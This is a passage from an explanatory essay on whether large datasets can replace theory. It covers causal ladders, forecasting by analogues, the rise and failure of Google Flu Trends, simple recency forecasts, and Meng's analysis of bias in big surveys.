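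*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) states that information from a lower rung almost never settles a question on a higher one. Pearl has concluded from this that deep learning's achievements "amount to just curve fitting" (quoted in Sanjuán, 2020, *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science*).

The best reply is that data can reach the rung of doing if someone intervenes while collecting them. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) states that each step up the ladder requires stronger assumptions *or* data. A company that shows two versions of a web page to randomly chosen visitors can measure which one sells more without knowing why. The systems that Sutton favours, which learn from the results of their own actions, collect this kind of data constantly. So the ladder is an argument for experiments at least as much as for theories. The lowest rung is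 also enough for many decisions, such as when a Farecast user should buy a ticket.

### Many mechanisms, one dataset

Pearl's barometer has two possible explanations, only one of them plausible, but in real science there may be many plausible ones. The statistician Tyler McCormick (2026) argues in *Position* that this is normal when researchers try to discover mechanisms from large observational datasets. They usually observe *proxies*, which are measurable things associated with the causes, rather than the causes themselves, and different mechanisms can produce exactly the same proxies.

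McCormick's historical example is the theory that bad air, or miasma, caused epidemics. Foul smells, damp ground and sewage did predict disease, and the cleanups inspired by the theory often improved people's health. But the records of where disease occurred also fitted the theory that germs caused it, since sewage carries germs as well as smells. More records of the same kind could not have shown which theory was right. Scientists needed new kinds of evidence, such as comparisons between people with different water supplies during cholera outbreaks, and microbes grown in a laboratory. The example also partly supports Anderson's side, because people who acted on the correlation saved lives even though they were wrong about the mechanism.

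Gregor Mendel's pea experiments allow a more exact comparison. Mendel crossed plants that had round yellow seeds with plants that had wrinkled green ones. All the offspring had round yellow seeds, and when he crossed these with each other, the four combinations of shape and colour appeared in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel explained this with pairs of hereditary factors. McCormick constructs a rival explanation without heredity, in which two weighted coin flips determine each seed's shape and colour, with a 3/4 chance of round and a 3/4 chance of yellow. This gives the same ratio, so no number of these seeds could distinguish the two explanations. Crossing a round yellow hybrid with a wrinkled green plant can distinguish them, because Mendel's theory predicts equal numbers of all four types, whereas the coins still give 9:3:3:1.

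McCormick then trained 60 small neural networks on 6,000 simulated seeds from the ordinary cross and tested them on the different one. McCormick measured their disagreement by adding up how far each network's four probabilities lay from the group's average. This came to 0.095 among the networks that had scored almost equally well on held-out data, and fell to 0.029 when the training data included several kinds of cross, each labelled. The drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second set of networks was trained on examples of the cross in question. But the first result does show that networks with nearly the same held-out score can make different predictions about a situation missing from their data.

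McCormick also gives a simple proof that no cleverer method could solve the problem. If two mechanisms produce identical data but imply different answers, any method that uses only the data must respond in the same way to both, so it will be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

McCormick grants that bigger datasets may eventually pick out the true mechanism if they add new conditions, new interventions or more direct measurements, but more data of the same kind cannot help. It is an open question whether the text of the whole web is varied enough to do this, since it contains reports of countless experiments and accidents that nobody gathered for the purpose. McCormick would say that such variety is the missing structure, and would want researchers to show that the text contains it. McCormick also accepts that people often have good reason to act before they know the mechanism.

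### Looking for the past that resembles today

The last argument concerns forecasting. The simplest way to forecast without a theory, called the method of analogues, is to find a past day that closely resembles today and predict that tomorrow will be like the day that followed it. In *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, Hosni and Vulpiani (2017) use this method to test Anderson's claim in a setting that should favour it, where the same conditions always lead to the same results.

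Such a system will eventually return close to any state it has been in, so a good match always turns up, but the wait can be long. A lemma proved by the mathematician Mark Kac in 1947 gives the average wait as one divided by the probability of the state. For example, a state that the system occupies 1% of the time comes back about once every 100 steps.

Now suppose that a match must be within 5% on every variable. One can picture each variable's range as cut into 20 slices, with a match only if today and the past day fall into the same slice every time. With one variable this takes about 20 past cases, and with two it takes 20 × 20, or 400. In general, for precision ε and D variables,

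$$\text{cases needed} \approx \left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{D}$$

At 5% precision, five variables require 20⁵, or 3.2 million, cases, which is almost 9,000 years of daily records. Ten variables require 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, which would take 28 billion years of daily records, twice the age of the universe. At 1% precision, each additional variable multiplies the requirement by 100. Only variables that move independently count, so two thermometers in the same garden count as little more than one.

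The meteorologist Edward Lorenz tried forecasting from analogues, or similar past states, on North American weather in the 1960s and concluded that the recorded history of the atmosphere probably contained no truly good match. *Prediction and Inference* (2024) estimates the atmosphere's dimension, D, at between 1,000 and 10,000, compared with three or four in systems where the method has worked. *The prediction of future from the past* (2012), which also relies on Kac's lemma, found analogues practical only when D is low. The number of variables is a bigger obstacle than chaos, the tendency of small differences to grow. *Contraction versus Recurrence* (2026) reports that in one modern technique that uses analogues to update forecasts, the search for them gets much worse above about 20 dimensions.

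Weather forecasting succeeded by simplifying the physics of the atmosphere. In the 1920s Lewis Fry Richardson proposed calculating the weather from the physics of moving air and heat. His equations were correct but too detailed, since they also described fast waves in the air that have no effect on the weather and made the calculations unstable. In the 1950s Jule Charney and John von Neumann removed these waves from the equations, and computers could then calculate forecasts. Hosni and Vulpiani consider choosing the right variables the decisive step, and they know of no automatic way to do it.

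This arithmetic applies to programs that look things up, but a learned model doesn't have to work that way. Suppose the price of a flat depends on ten features, each with 20 possible values, and each value adds or subtracts a fixed sum. There are 20¹⁰ possible flats but only 200 sums to learn, and a few thousand sales might be enough to learn them. The model could then price a flat even if no flat with the same combination of features had ever been sold.

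Sanjuán describes a program that Edward Ott and his colleagues trained on records of a simulated chaotic system, without giving it the underlying equation. Forecasts of such a system usually become useless after roughly one *Lyapunov time*, the time in which two almost identical states drift clearly apart. The program's forecasts remained useful for eight Lyapunov times. Adding an approximate physical model extended this to twelve, so theory still helped. Simulated records are much cleaner than those from nature, but learned models have since forecast the real weather very well.

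Hosni and Vulpiani's calculation therefore rules out only one way of doing without theory. Other ways need less data because they assume more. In the example of the flats, the program assumes that each feature adds a fixed amount to the price. If a sea view is worth more on the tenth floor than on the first, that assumption is false, and the program's estimates will be least accurate for flats unlike any in its sales data.

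## Google Flu Trends and whether correlations last

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. Google launched it in November 2008, five months after Anderson's essay, and closed it in 2015. Its history tests the first premise, that relations found in large datasets continue to hold when they are put to use. The engineers looked for correlations among tens of millions of search queries without using any knowledge of flu, then published weekly estimates that anyone could compare with the official figures.

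The official flu figures come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Nearly 3,000 healthcare providers tell the CDC each week how many of their patients have an influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or a sore throat. The CDC takes one to two weeks to collect and publish these reports, and Google wanted to estimate flu levels sooner.

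### From 50 million queries to one number

In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) used five years of Google's search logs. For each of the 50 million most common queries in the United States, they counted weekly searches in each state. They treated each exact string of words as a separate query, so "flu indications" and "indications of flu" were counted separately. They divided each count by the total number of searches in the same state and week, so that growth in Google's traffic would not look like an epidemic.

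Ginsberg and colleagues then tried every query on its own as a predictor of the CDC's figure in each of nine regions, which meant fitting 450 million models. They had 128 weeks of flu-season data, from September 2003 to March 2007. The program fitted each model to 96 of those weeks and measured its correlation with the CDC's figures in the other 32, repeating this until every week had been used for testing. A query's score was its average correlation over all the tests and regions. They described the method as "requiring no prior knowledge about influenza".

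Next they added up the shares of the highest-scoring queries and tested how many to include. The fit was best with the top 45, all of which were related to flu, such as symptoms, remedies or complications like pneumonia. Of the next 55 queries, 19 were unrelated to flu, including some about high school basketball, which is played at the same time of year. Accuracy fell sharply when the 81st query, "oscar nominations", was added. In the original account the cut-off at 45 came from the fit, though people often say that engineers weeded out basketball by hand.

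The final model was

$$\text{logit}(P) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(Q) + \varepsilon$$

where P is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, Q is the combined share of the 45 queries among all searches, and ε is the error. The logit of a share x is ln(x/(1 − x)), the logarithm of its odds, and using it stops the model from ever estimating a share below zero or above 100%. The data determine only β₀ and β₁. If β₁ were 1, for example, then a doubling of flu-related searches would mean roughly twice as many flu-related visits, as long as both shares are small.

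The original equation has one variable, the sum of the 45 query shares, and uses the same two fitted numbers for every region. Google engineers Copeland, Romano and colleagues confirmed this in their 2013 review of the system, *Google Disease Trends*. They call the model univariate and treat the lack of separate weights as a weakness, because a popular query then has a large influence even if it is a poor guide to flu. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) instead describes Google as combining 45 variables linearly, which suggests that each query had its own weight.

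A model with only two parameters fitted to 1,152 data points (128 weeks in nine regions) is very unlikely to overfit. If Google Flu Trends overfitted, it did so earlier, when the program picked 45 queries out of 50 million.

Over the weeks used for fitting, the model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.90 with the CDC's figures. Ginsberg and colleagues then tested the model on 42 later weeks, up to May 2008, that they had not used to build it. The correlation averaged 0.97 across regions, with a low of 0.92.

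### How good a match luck can produce

With 50 million candidates, some queries were bound to match the flu figures well by accident. A rough calculation shows how well. Suppose that none of the k candidates has anything to do with flu, and that there are n independent data points. The probability that one such candidate reaches a correlation of at least r, positive or negative, is very roughly

$$(1 - r^2)^{(n-2)/2}$$

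The luckiest of k candidates should reach about the level that only one in k exceeds. Setting the expression equal to 1/k and solving for r² gives

$$r^2 \approx 1 - k^{-2/(n-2)}$$

For 50 million candidates, this works out as follows.

| Independent points | Best correlation by luck |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.93 |
| 40 | 0.78 |
| 128 | 0.50 |
| 1,152 | 0.17 |

This example shows why the number of independent points matters so much. It does not reconstruct Google's procedure, which averaged over regions and used related queries. If the 128 weeks were independent, luck alone would give a correlation of only about 0.5. But they are not independent, because flu levels in one week are close to those of the week before, and all 128 weeks come from just four winters, each with a rise, a peak and a fall. If they contain only as much information as 20 independent points, an unrelated query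 could reach a correlation of 0.93.

The nine regions gave some protection against chance correlations. Ginsberg and colleagues pointed out that a random query is much less likely to match the flu figures in all nine than in one. But this doesn't help with queries about basketball, which people play in winter in every region. Basketball and flu are correlated because both depend on the time of year, much as the barometer and the storm both depend on air pressure. A basketball query would even pass a held-out test, provided that flu came in winter in the test data too.

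The 0.97 correlation is therefore good evidence that the 45 queries were not mostly flukes, since flukes would have failed on new weeks. It is little evidence of how the model would do in an unusual year, because the test period contained one ordinary winter epidemic. Estimates can also correlate well with the true values and still be far off. Katsikopoulos and colleagues note that estimates of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with true values of 12, 13, 14 and 15. Ginsberg and colleagues also did not compare their model with any simpler forecast, and this omission later became the centre of the dispute.

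### Seven years of estimates

In the spring of 2009, a few months after the Google Flu Trends paper appeared, a new strain of H1N1 influenza, known as swine flu, spread from Mexico to the United States and then around the world. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, found that between late March and early August the model's estimates had a correlation of only 0.29 with the CDC's figures. Cook and most of her co-authors worked at Google, and one was at the CDC.

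Cook and colleagues traced much of the problem to the choice of queries. Searches about complications of flu, such as pneumonia and bronchitis, made up 48% of the model's search volume, while searches about flu symptoms made up only 8%. During the pandemic, people searched for complications less than the old pattern predicted, but searches for "symptoms of flu" still followed the official figures closely. All of these queries had risen and fallen together in ordinary winters, so the earlier data gave no basis for favoring that one. Cook and colleagues also thought that people might use different words when they fall ill in summer, and that nervous patients with mild symptoms might have gone to the doctor more readily, which would have changed the CDC's figures.

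Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, judged the failure more harshly. They measured illness above the seasonal norm and found that Google's estimates for the spring wave were 30 to 40 times too low. In New York City, flu-like illness accounted for 14.3% of emergency department visits at the peak, while Google's estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4%.

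Yet Olson and colleagues found a national R² of 0.91, or a correlation of about 0.95, for nearly the same months in which Cook and colleagues found 0.29. Part of the difference may be that Cook and colleagues left out two weeks of intense news coverage. A system that misses a pandemic can still have a correlation of 0.95 if its estimates rise and fall slightly at the right times.

In September 2009 Google retrained the model on data that included the first months of the pandemic. The new version used about 160 queries, and searches about flu symptoms made up 69% of the volume. As expected, it matched the spring wave well, since that wave was in its training data. More impressively, it then tracked the larger autumn wave with a correlation of 0.985.

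Google then left the model alone for four years because it seemed to be working. According to Copeland and colleagues, the average error from the launch in 2008 until the 2012–13 season was 0.30 percentage points, and the largest was 1.13. But from August 2011 to September 2013, Google's estimate was higher than the CDC's figure in 100 of 108 weeks. The worst miss came in the week starting January 13, 2013, when the CDC reported that 4.52% of visits were for flu-like illness and Google estimated 10.56%.

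Google revised the system again for 2013–14, but its engineers' accounts of the revision conflict. Copeland and colleagues had announced a new statistical method, while Stefansen (2014), in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, wrote that the 2013–14 model was the old one retrained. The revised model's estimates were still too high in 23 of the next 31 weeks, and its peak was about 30% above the CDC's. For the 2014–15 season, Google built a model that took in the CDC's figures as the season went on. Until then, the system had used official data only for training, not to correct its estimates between updates.

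Kandula and Shaman (2019) reported in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* that the last model did not do markedly better than its predecessors. Google closed the public website in August 2015. Its announcement, *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015), did not mention the errors. It said the company would pass its search data to the CDC and to researchers at Columbia University and at Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard, who could build their own models.

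### The news, or Google itself?

Copeland and colleagues at Google blamed the error on heavy news coverage of flu in the winter of 2012–13, which they argued led worried but healthy people to search for it. The engineers knew this could happen. When the system launched in 2008, the *New York Times* printed one of its queries, and searches for that query immediately rose. The engineers had built a detector for such spikes, but they designed it for bursts of three to seven days, and in 2012–13 the extra searches lasted all season.

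Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues doubted this explanation in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014). The bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the 2009 pandemic had also caused media panics, but the model had performed adequately in both cases. (The system did not exist during the bird flu scare, but the model fitted data from that period well.) The chart Google offered as evidence seemed to contain no news data from before 2010. The errors, in relative terms, also began before the winter in question. Google's estimate was already about 65% too high in the first week of 2012, but this attracted little attention because there was little flu at the time.

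Lazer and colleagues had two explanations of their own, one of which was overfitting. They thought that matching 50 million queries to 1,152 data points would very likely turn up queries with no lasting connection to flu, and that the match between basketball searches and flu data should have been a warning. On this view, the original model was partly detecting winter, so it missed an epidemic that began in spring.

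The evidence for overfitting is mixed. As Cook and colleagues pointed out, the model's 0.97 correlation on unseen weeks counts against it. The 2009 failure looks more like distribution shift. Queries about pneumonia and bronchitis had a real connection with flu-like illness in ordinary winters, but the connection weakened when the season and the virus changed, and more data from ordinary winters would not have revealed that.

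Their other explanation was that Google had changed its own search engine. In June 2011 it began suggesting related searches, so someone who looked up flu might be prompted to search for flu treatments. In February 2012 it began listing possible diagnoses for people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough", which could have led more of them to look up the difference between flu and a cold. Searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell flu from a cold both closely tracked the errors of Google Flu Trends. By improving the search engine, Google's engineers were changing how the flu model's data was produced, while the model relied on a given level of flu always producing the same share of searches.

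*Blue team* changes, like these, are ones that the owner of a service makes for its own purposes and that happen to alter the data. *Red team* changes come from people who manipulate the data on purpose, as when a political campaign floods Twitter to make its candidate appear popular. *Bring back Google Flu Trends*, an essay defending the system, mentions both as possible influences on search volumes, though there is no sign that anyone tried to manipulate Google Flu Trends. Searches by healthy people reacting to the news fit neither category, because these people don't run the service and aren't trying to mislead anyone.

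The two categories require different precautions. Google could in principle have warned its flu team about every planned change to the search engine, whereas manipulators hide what they do. Google kept its list of queries secret so that publicity would not distort the searches, a reasonable precaution after the incident with the *New York Times*, but this also prevented outsiders from checking the model. Lazer and colleagues discovered that a file labelled as the 2009 model's results contained the 2008 model's results, and they could find nobody at Google to ask about it.

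For the same reason, nobody outside Google could determine what caused the errors of 2011–13. The argument that Google's changes to its search engine caused them rests on timing and on a correlation between certain searches and the errors. Google had the same kind of evidence when it blamed news coverage.

### Last week's figure

Google Flu Trends' errors were avoidable, whatever their cause. Flu levels change fairly slowly, so the CDC's older reports are a good guide to current levels. In weeks that were not used to fit the models, Google's estimates missed the CDC's figure by an average of 0.486 percentage points. A simple statistical model that used only the CDC's reports from earlier weeks and the time of year missed by 0.311. A model that combined that information with Google's estimates missed by 0.232.

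So the search data did contain useful information, but Google had thrown away a better source. The combined model worked well because Google's errors were predictable: if an estimate had been too high one week, the next would probably be too high as well. In simplified form, leaving out the seasonal terms and some of the older data, it was

$$F_t = a + b\,G_t + c\,F_{t-2} + d\,(G_{t-2} - F_{t-2})$$

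where F is the CDC's figure, G is Google's estimate and t is the week. The last term is Google's error two weeks ago, the most recent one that anybody would know. If Google tends to stay too high for weeks at a time, the data will make d negative and the model will lower its estimate accordingly.

The Messy Matters blog post *The Future is Yesterday* had reported early on that a model using two weeks of past official data beat one based on search volume, and that adding search volume to the first model improved it only slightly.

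Katsikopoulos and colleagues tried something even simpler. Their *recency heuristic* predicts that this week's figure will equal last week's:

$$p_t = o_{t-1}$$

Here p is the prediction and o is the figure the CDC observed. The rule has no parameters to fit. Between March 2007 and August 2015, it missed by an average of 0.20 percentage points and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. The rule also had the smaller error in most weeks in each of the ten regions the CDC used by then.

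That comparison makes the rule look slightly better than it was, because it uses the CDC's final figures, which include late reports that nobody had at the time. With the figures as the CDC first published them, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42. Google also had a small advantage in timing. It updated its estimate every day, while a user of the rule has to wait until Friday for the CDC to publish the previous week's figure.

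Katsikopoulos and colleagues gave three reasons for the result. First, Google's model was trained on years in which flu came in winter, whereas the rule uses only the most recent week's data and so adjusts to a summer outbreak almost at once. Second, the first two versions of Google's model got worse as they aged, while the rule was not fitted to past data and so could not go out of date. Third, people who search out of curiosity affect the number of searches in a way that they do not affect the number of doctor visits. The researchers concluded that simple rules can beat complex models when the world is changing quickly.

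### Simple or adaptable?

In *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2021), the economist Jennifer Castle accepted the result but argued that the rule wins because it is adaptable, not because it is simple. Predicting the long-run average every week would be even simpler, but it would be useless for flu.

Suppose that flu-like illness has long accounted for about 2% of visits and suddenly jumps to 5%, where it stays. A model fitted to the 2% level will be 3 points too low every week until somebody retrains it. The recency heuristic will be 3 points too low only in the first week and will then predict 5%, without anyone having to know that something changed or why. Economists call this forecast a *random walk*, and Castle said it works because the latest observation already reflects every influence on the outcome, including those that no model contains.

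The method carries over last week's random error and adds this week's, which doubles the variance of the forecast error. It also lags behind any trend. If cases double every week, last week's figure is half of what it should be, so the rule works badly at the start of a pandemic, when a forecast matters most. And it cannot show what would happen if schools closed. Castle thought that complex models could also learn to adapt, and cited a study by Jurgen Doornik which found that searches for "cough" and "high fever" helped to predict flu.

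She also denied that having many candidate variables must lead to overfitting. With 10,000 irrelevant candidates and a significance threshold of 1 in 10,000, only about one will pass by chance, by the same reasoning as in the table of lucky correlations above. But with Google's 50 million candidates, her threshold would let through about 5,000, so it would have to be far stricter. No threshold would exclude basketball searches, because their correlation with flu is real as long as flu comes in winter.

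In their *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues argued that narrowing 50 million queries to 45 did not prevent Google Flu Trends from failing. They distinguished *out-of-sample* tests, which use held-out cases from the same population as the training data, from *out-of-population* tests, which use cases from a different population, such as another country or the future. Strict statistical thresholds help a model pass an out-of-sample test but do not protect it against a shock like swine flu.

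They also tested a rule that projects recent trends forward:

$$p_t = o_{t-1} + a\,(o_{t-1} - o_{t-2})$$

With a = 0 this is the recency heuristic, and with a = 1 it predicts that flu will rise or fall by as much as it did last week. Fitting a to earlier years gave a value of 0.44, which reduced the average error only slightly. This suggests most of the benefit comes from knowing the latest level of flu.

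Castle seems to be right about why the rule works. Katsikopoulos and colleagues granted that her analysis shows when the rule should do well, and their own evidence fits it. When they updated a plain regression on last week's figure every week, it did about as well as the rule. They present the rule as an application of the psychological theory that people tend to rely on recent experience when things change. That theory describes people's habits, but the rule works for flu because flu levels change slowly from week to week and thousands of clinics keep reporting them.

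One disease in one country is also weak evidence for a general preference for simple rules, as Ben Taieb and Taylor objected in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*. They noted that forecasts that combine several models have often beaten simple benchmarks, but agreed that every complex model should be compared with such benchmarks.

### Repairing the signal

Kandula and Shaman tested whether a routine correction could have rescued Google's estimates. They used a random forest, the method Breiman had promoted, to estimate the current level of flu from seven numbers: the CDC's figures for the three most recent weeks available, and Google's estimates for those weeks and the current one. They used standard software without adapting it to influenza, and trained the model only on data that would have been available at the time.

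Outside the 2012–13 season, the correction cut Google's average squared error by 44%. For 2012–13, the paper's summary gives an 80% reduction, but its detailed results show a drop from 5.753 to 0.617, which is 89%. Squared error counts large misses heavily, so much of this gain came from the weeks around the peak, when the uncorrected estimates were furthest off.

Kandula and Shaman also objected to judging Google against the CDC's final figures alone. Officials have to act on the CDC's first figures, which are incomplete and sometimes wrong. Measured against the final figures, Google's squared error was on average 2.5 times that of the first figures, again leaving out 2012–13. Kandula and Shaman report that the corrected estimates were more accurate than the first figures and available sooner. The accuracy claim is less secure than the rest, because the first figures' average squared error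 was below the corrected estimates' 0.215 in one of their comparisons (0.143) and above it in another (0.301).

The corrected signal also improved forecasts of flu one to four weeks ahead. When Kandula and Shaman added it to the CDC's data, the average squared error fell by about a fifth, from 0.761 to 0.605. It helped at every lead time and in every season, although it made the forecasts slightly worse in two of the ten regions. They concluded that Google Flu Trends got its bad reputation by failing as a replacement for traditional surveillance, even though its designers, Ginsberg and colleagues, had written in 2009 that it should not be used that way.

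### Theory, a baseline or upkeep

A theory of flu would have helped Google Flu Trends in 2009, but it would not have prevented the overestimates of 2012–13. In 2009, someone who asked why each query should rise with flu might have trusted "symptoms of flu", which kept working, over "symptoms of bronchitis". The retrained model relied mostly on searches about symptoms, and it still overshot in 2012–13. To prevent that, the engineers would have needed to know how healthy people react to the news, or how a redesigned search page changes what people type.

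Ginsberg and colleagues warned in their original paper that panic among healthy people could inflate the estimates, and that a drug recall could set off a false alarm. They understood the risk correctly, but the model's only safeguard against it was a spike detector that could not handle a long spike.

The easiest improvement would have been for Google to publish the previous week's CDC figure beside its own estimate from the start, as a baseline. Everyone could then have seen how little the searches added, long before the winter of 2012–13. But a baseline only exposes errors, and someone still has to correct them.

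The evidence is strongest for upkeep of the model. Copeland and colleagues calculated that retraining the old model on data up to 2012 would have lowered its estimate for the worst week from 10.56% to 8.21%, removing about two fifths of the excess over the true figure of 4.52%. A newer method called ElasticNet, which gives each query its own weight and penalises large weights, lowered the estimate to 5.82%, though the engineers chose it after seeing the old model's errors that season. Kandula and Shaman's weekly correction also removed most of the error, without explaining why Google's estimates were too high.

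This partly supports Anderson's side. A program with no information about viruses, search pages or newspapers kept a drifting correlation useful by comparing it with recent results. But it needed the CDC's network to keep measuring flu independently of Google, using a definition of illness that doctors had drawn up. The first premise holds here only on that condition. Stefansen thought Google Flu Trends could be especially valuable in countries with no official flu tracking, but nobody there could have noticed if the estimates had gone wrong.

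### Search data in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use searches to track disease, usually with more caution. In July 2025, Google announced a test version of an official way to download search trends (listed in the references of *GoogleTrendArchive*, 2026). *Paediatric invasive group A streptococcal infections and associations with viral infections*, a 2025 study of 15 European countries, used monthly searches about bronchiolitis, flu and chickenpox to estimate how widely the viruses that cause them were circulating. It used broad search topics that cover different spellings and languages, and it needed only the timing and relative size of each epidemic, not the number of people ill.

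Another study from 2025, *A Deep Learning Framework for Using Search Engine Data*, used neural networks to predict flu-like illness from searches in China. *Digital Prescription–Based Influenza Activity Forecasting in Jiangxi Province, China*, published in September 2026, drew on several sources, including online prescriptions, and warned that search trends may reflect media attention instead of disease. The October 2026 study *Learning from pandemics* looked for search terms that stay reliable across seasonal flu, pandemic flu and COVID-19. It began with terms chosen to cover symptoms, treatments, personal care and institutions, whereas Google had started with 50 million queries on every subject.

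*Dengue nowcasting in Brazil by combining official surveillance data and Google Trends*, published in August 2025, compared several ways of estimating the current number of dengue cases. The recency heuristic, which repeats the previous week's reported count, gave estimates that were far too low because reports arrive late and the latest count is always incomplete. A model that used only search data had the lowest error in most states, and adding reported cases did not notably improve it.

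## Whether more data cures biased data

The case for scale also assumed that size removes error, which is true only of random error. Random error averages out over many cases because it makes some results too high and others too low, whereas bias pushes results in one direction and remains after averaging. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose the US presidential election, based on more than 2.3 million replies to its poll. Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states.

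Many large datasets resemble that poll, because they cover whoever happened to reply, click or enrol. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018) derived a formula for the error in the average of such a dataset.

### Meng's identity

Suppose we want to measure something about each person in a population, such as whether they will vote for Donald Trump. Let G be 1 for a person who will and 0 for a person who won't. Let R be 1 for a person whose answer is in the dataset and 0 for everyone else. The average of R over the population is f, the share of people recorded.

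Multiplying G by R removes everyone who isn't in the dataset, so the average among recorded people is the population average of RG divided by f. The error is the difference between this and the true average of G:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\overline{RG}}{f} - \overline{G} = \frac{\overline{RG} - f\,\overline{G}}{f}$$

The top of the last fraction is the covariance of R and G, which equals their correlation ρ times the standard deviation, or typical spread, of each. R is always 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is √(f(1−f)). Writing σ for the standard deviation of G and dividing by f gives

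$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

The correlation ρ measures bias. It is negative if Trump's supporters are less likely than other people to be in the dataset. In a random sample it is close to zero, because chance alone decides who gets in. The square root depends on how much of the population is missing. It is about 10 if the dataset covers 1% of people, 1 if it covers half, and 0 if it covers everyone. The spread σ reflects how much people differ. It would be 0 if they all voted the same way, and asking one person would then be enough.

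The identity is algebra and holds for any dataset whose recorded answers are true. But nobody can calculate ρ from the dataset alone, since R is 1 for everyone in it. A held-out test doesn't help either, because the people missing from the dataset are also missing from the part set aside for testing.

### 2.3 million voters

Meng guessed that all the polls from the last weeks of the 2016 campaign had together reached at most 1% of eligible US voters, or about 2.3 million people. Suppose that exactly half of all voters support Trump, and that 0.95% of these supporters answer a poll, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. The correlation is then about −0.005, which is roughly what Meng found by comparing a large election survey with the actual results. The error is

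$$-0.005 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.99}{0.01}} \times 0.5 \approx -0.025$$

so the polls put Trump at 47.5% instead of 50%.

The *effective sample size* of a dataset is the size of a simple random sample that would be equally accurate. A random sample of n people typically misses by about σ/√n. Setting this equal to the size of the error in Meng's identity and solving for n gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{(1-f)\,\rho^2} = \frac{0.01}{0.99 \times 0.005^2} \approx 400$$

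The 2.3 million answers are worth about as much as 400 from a random sample.

A pollster who used the standard formula would not notice. The usual margin of error is roughly 1/√n and covers random error only. For 2.3 million answers it is 0.07 percentage points, so the pollster would report a 95% confidence interval from 47.43% to 47.57%. The actual error is 38 times the margin. With the same bias of 2.5 points, a smaller poll would be less misleading:

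| Answers | Margin of error (points) | Chance that the interval contains the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5 | 84% |
| 1,600 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 2.3 million | 0.07 | practically zero |

Meng named this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." In the blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), the statistician Andrew Gelman objected that extra data don't increase the bias, since a smaller sample would be just as biased. Meng agreed, and attributed the paradox to people miscalculating their error bars.

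Size does cure bias once a dataset covers nearly everyone, but the share required can be very high. Jens Mehrhoff (2017), of Germany's central bank, calculated that with a correlation of 0.05 a dataset would have to include half of all Americans to beat a random sample of 400. With a correlation of 0.5 it would need more than 99% of them. Meng also compared administrative records covering 80% of a population with a survey of 1% of it that had a 60% response rate. The records are more accurate unless their correlation is more than about 26 times as large as the survey's, and Meng would normally trust them. For records that cover only half the population, the factor drops to 13, and Meng was no longer confident in them.

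Meng drew a further conclusion, that for a given ρ a biased dataset falls further behind a random sample of the same size as the population grows. Roderick Little, another statistician, disputed its importance in 2023. According to the summary on Dominic Ricottone's wiki, Little wrote the error as

$$\text{error} = (1-f)\,(\overline{G}_{\text{recorded}} - \overline{G}_{\text{missing}})$$

where population size matters only through f. Both formulas are correct. They suggest different things about large populations because Meng imagines the correlation staying the same from one population to the next, while Little's formula makes it natural to imagine a constant gap between the people recorded and the people missing. Elections have not settled which is more realistic. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, found that in 2024 a large survey's errors for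 Trump, measured against the expected random error, grew with the size of the state, as Meng's version predicts. But the survey covered a similar share of voters in every state, and in that case a constant gap would produce the same pattern.

### Three surveys and an official count

Researchers rarely know the true value of what a survey estimates. COVID-19 vaccination was an exception, because the CDC counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the CDC's figures for first doses among adults with the estimates from three online surveys.

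| Survey | Answers | Recruitment | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations in Facebook's news feed | 17 points too high |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | Texts and emails to randomly chosen households | 14 points too high |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per round | A standing panel, recruited by post from random addresses | 4 points too high |

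In April the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10, and by May the effective sample size of the Census Bureau's survey was also less than 1% of its nominal size. The confidence intervals around the Facebook estimates were too narrow to see on a chart, and they did not contain the CDC's official figure. The Axios–Ipsos survey's intervals contained it in 10 of 11 rounds. The CDC's figure has errors too, but even if it was off by 5%, the Facebook estimate was still at least 14 points too high.

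This is strong evidence against relying on size, but it supports relying on small surveys less strongly. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the official figure. A study of 34 German surveys, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, found that their estimates of the vaccination rate ranged from 10.7 percentage points too low to 17.8 points too high.

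The surveys also worded their questions differently. The two large ones asked people whether they had had the vaccine. Axios–Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the answers. People may find it easier to admit they are unvaccinated when they can also choose "Yes, a member of my immediate family". If so, part of the difference between the surveys' estimates came from false answers, and Meng's identity assumes there are none. Nobody tested the two wordings on the same population.

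### Levels and changes

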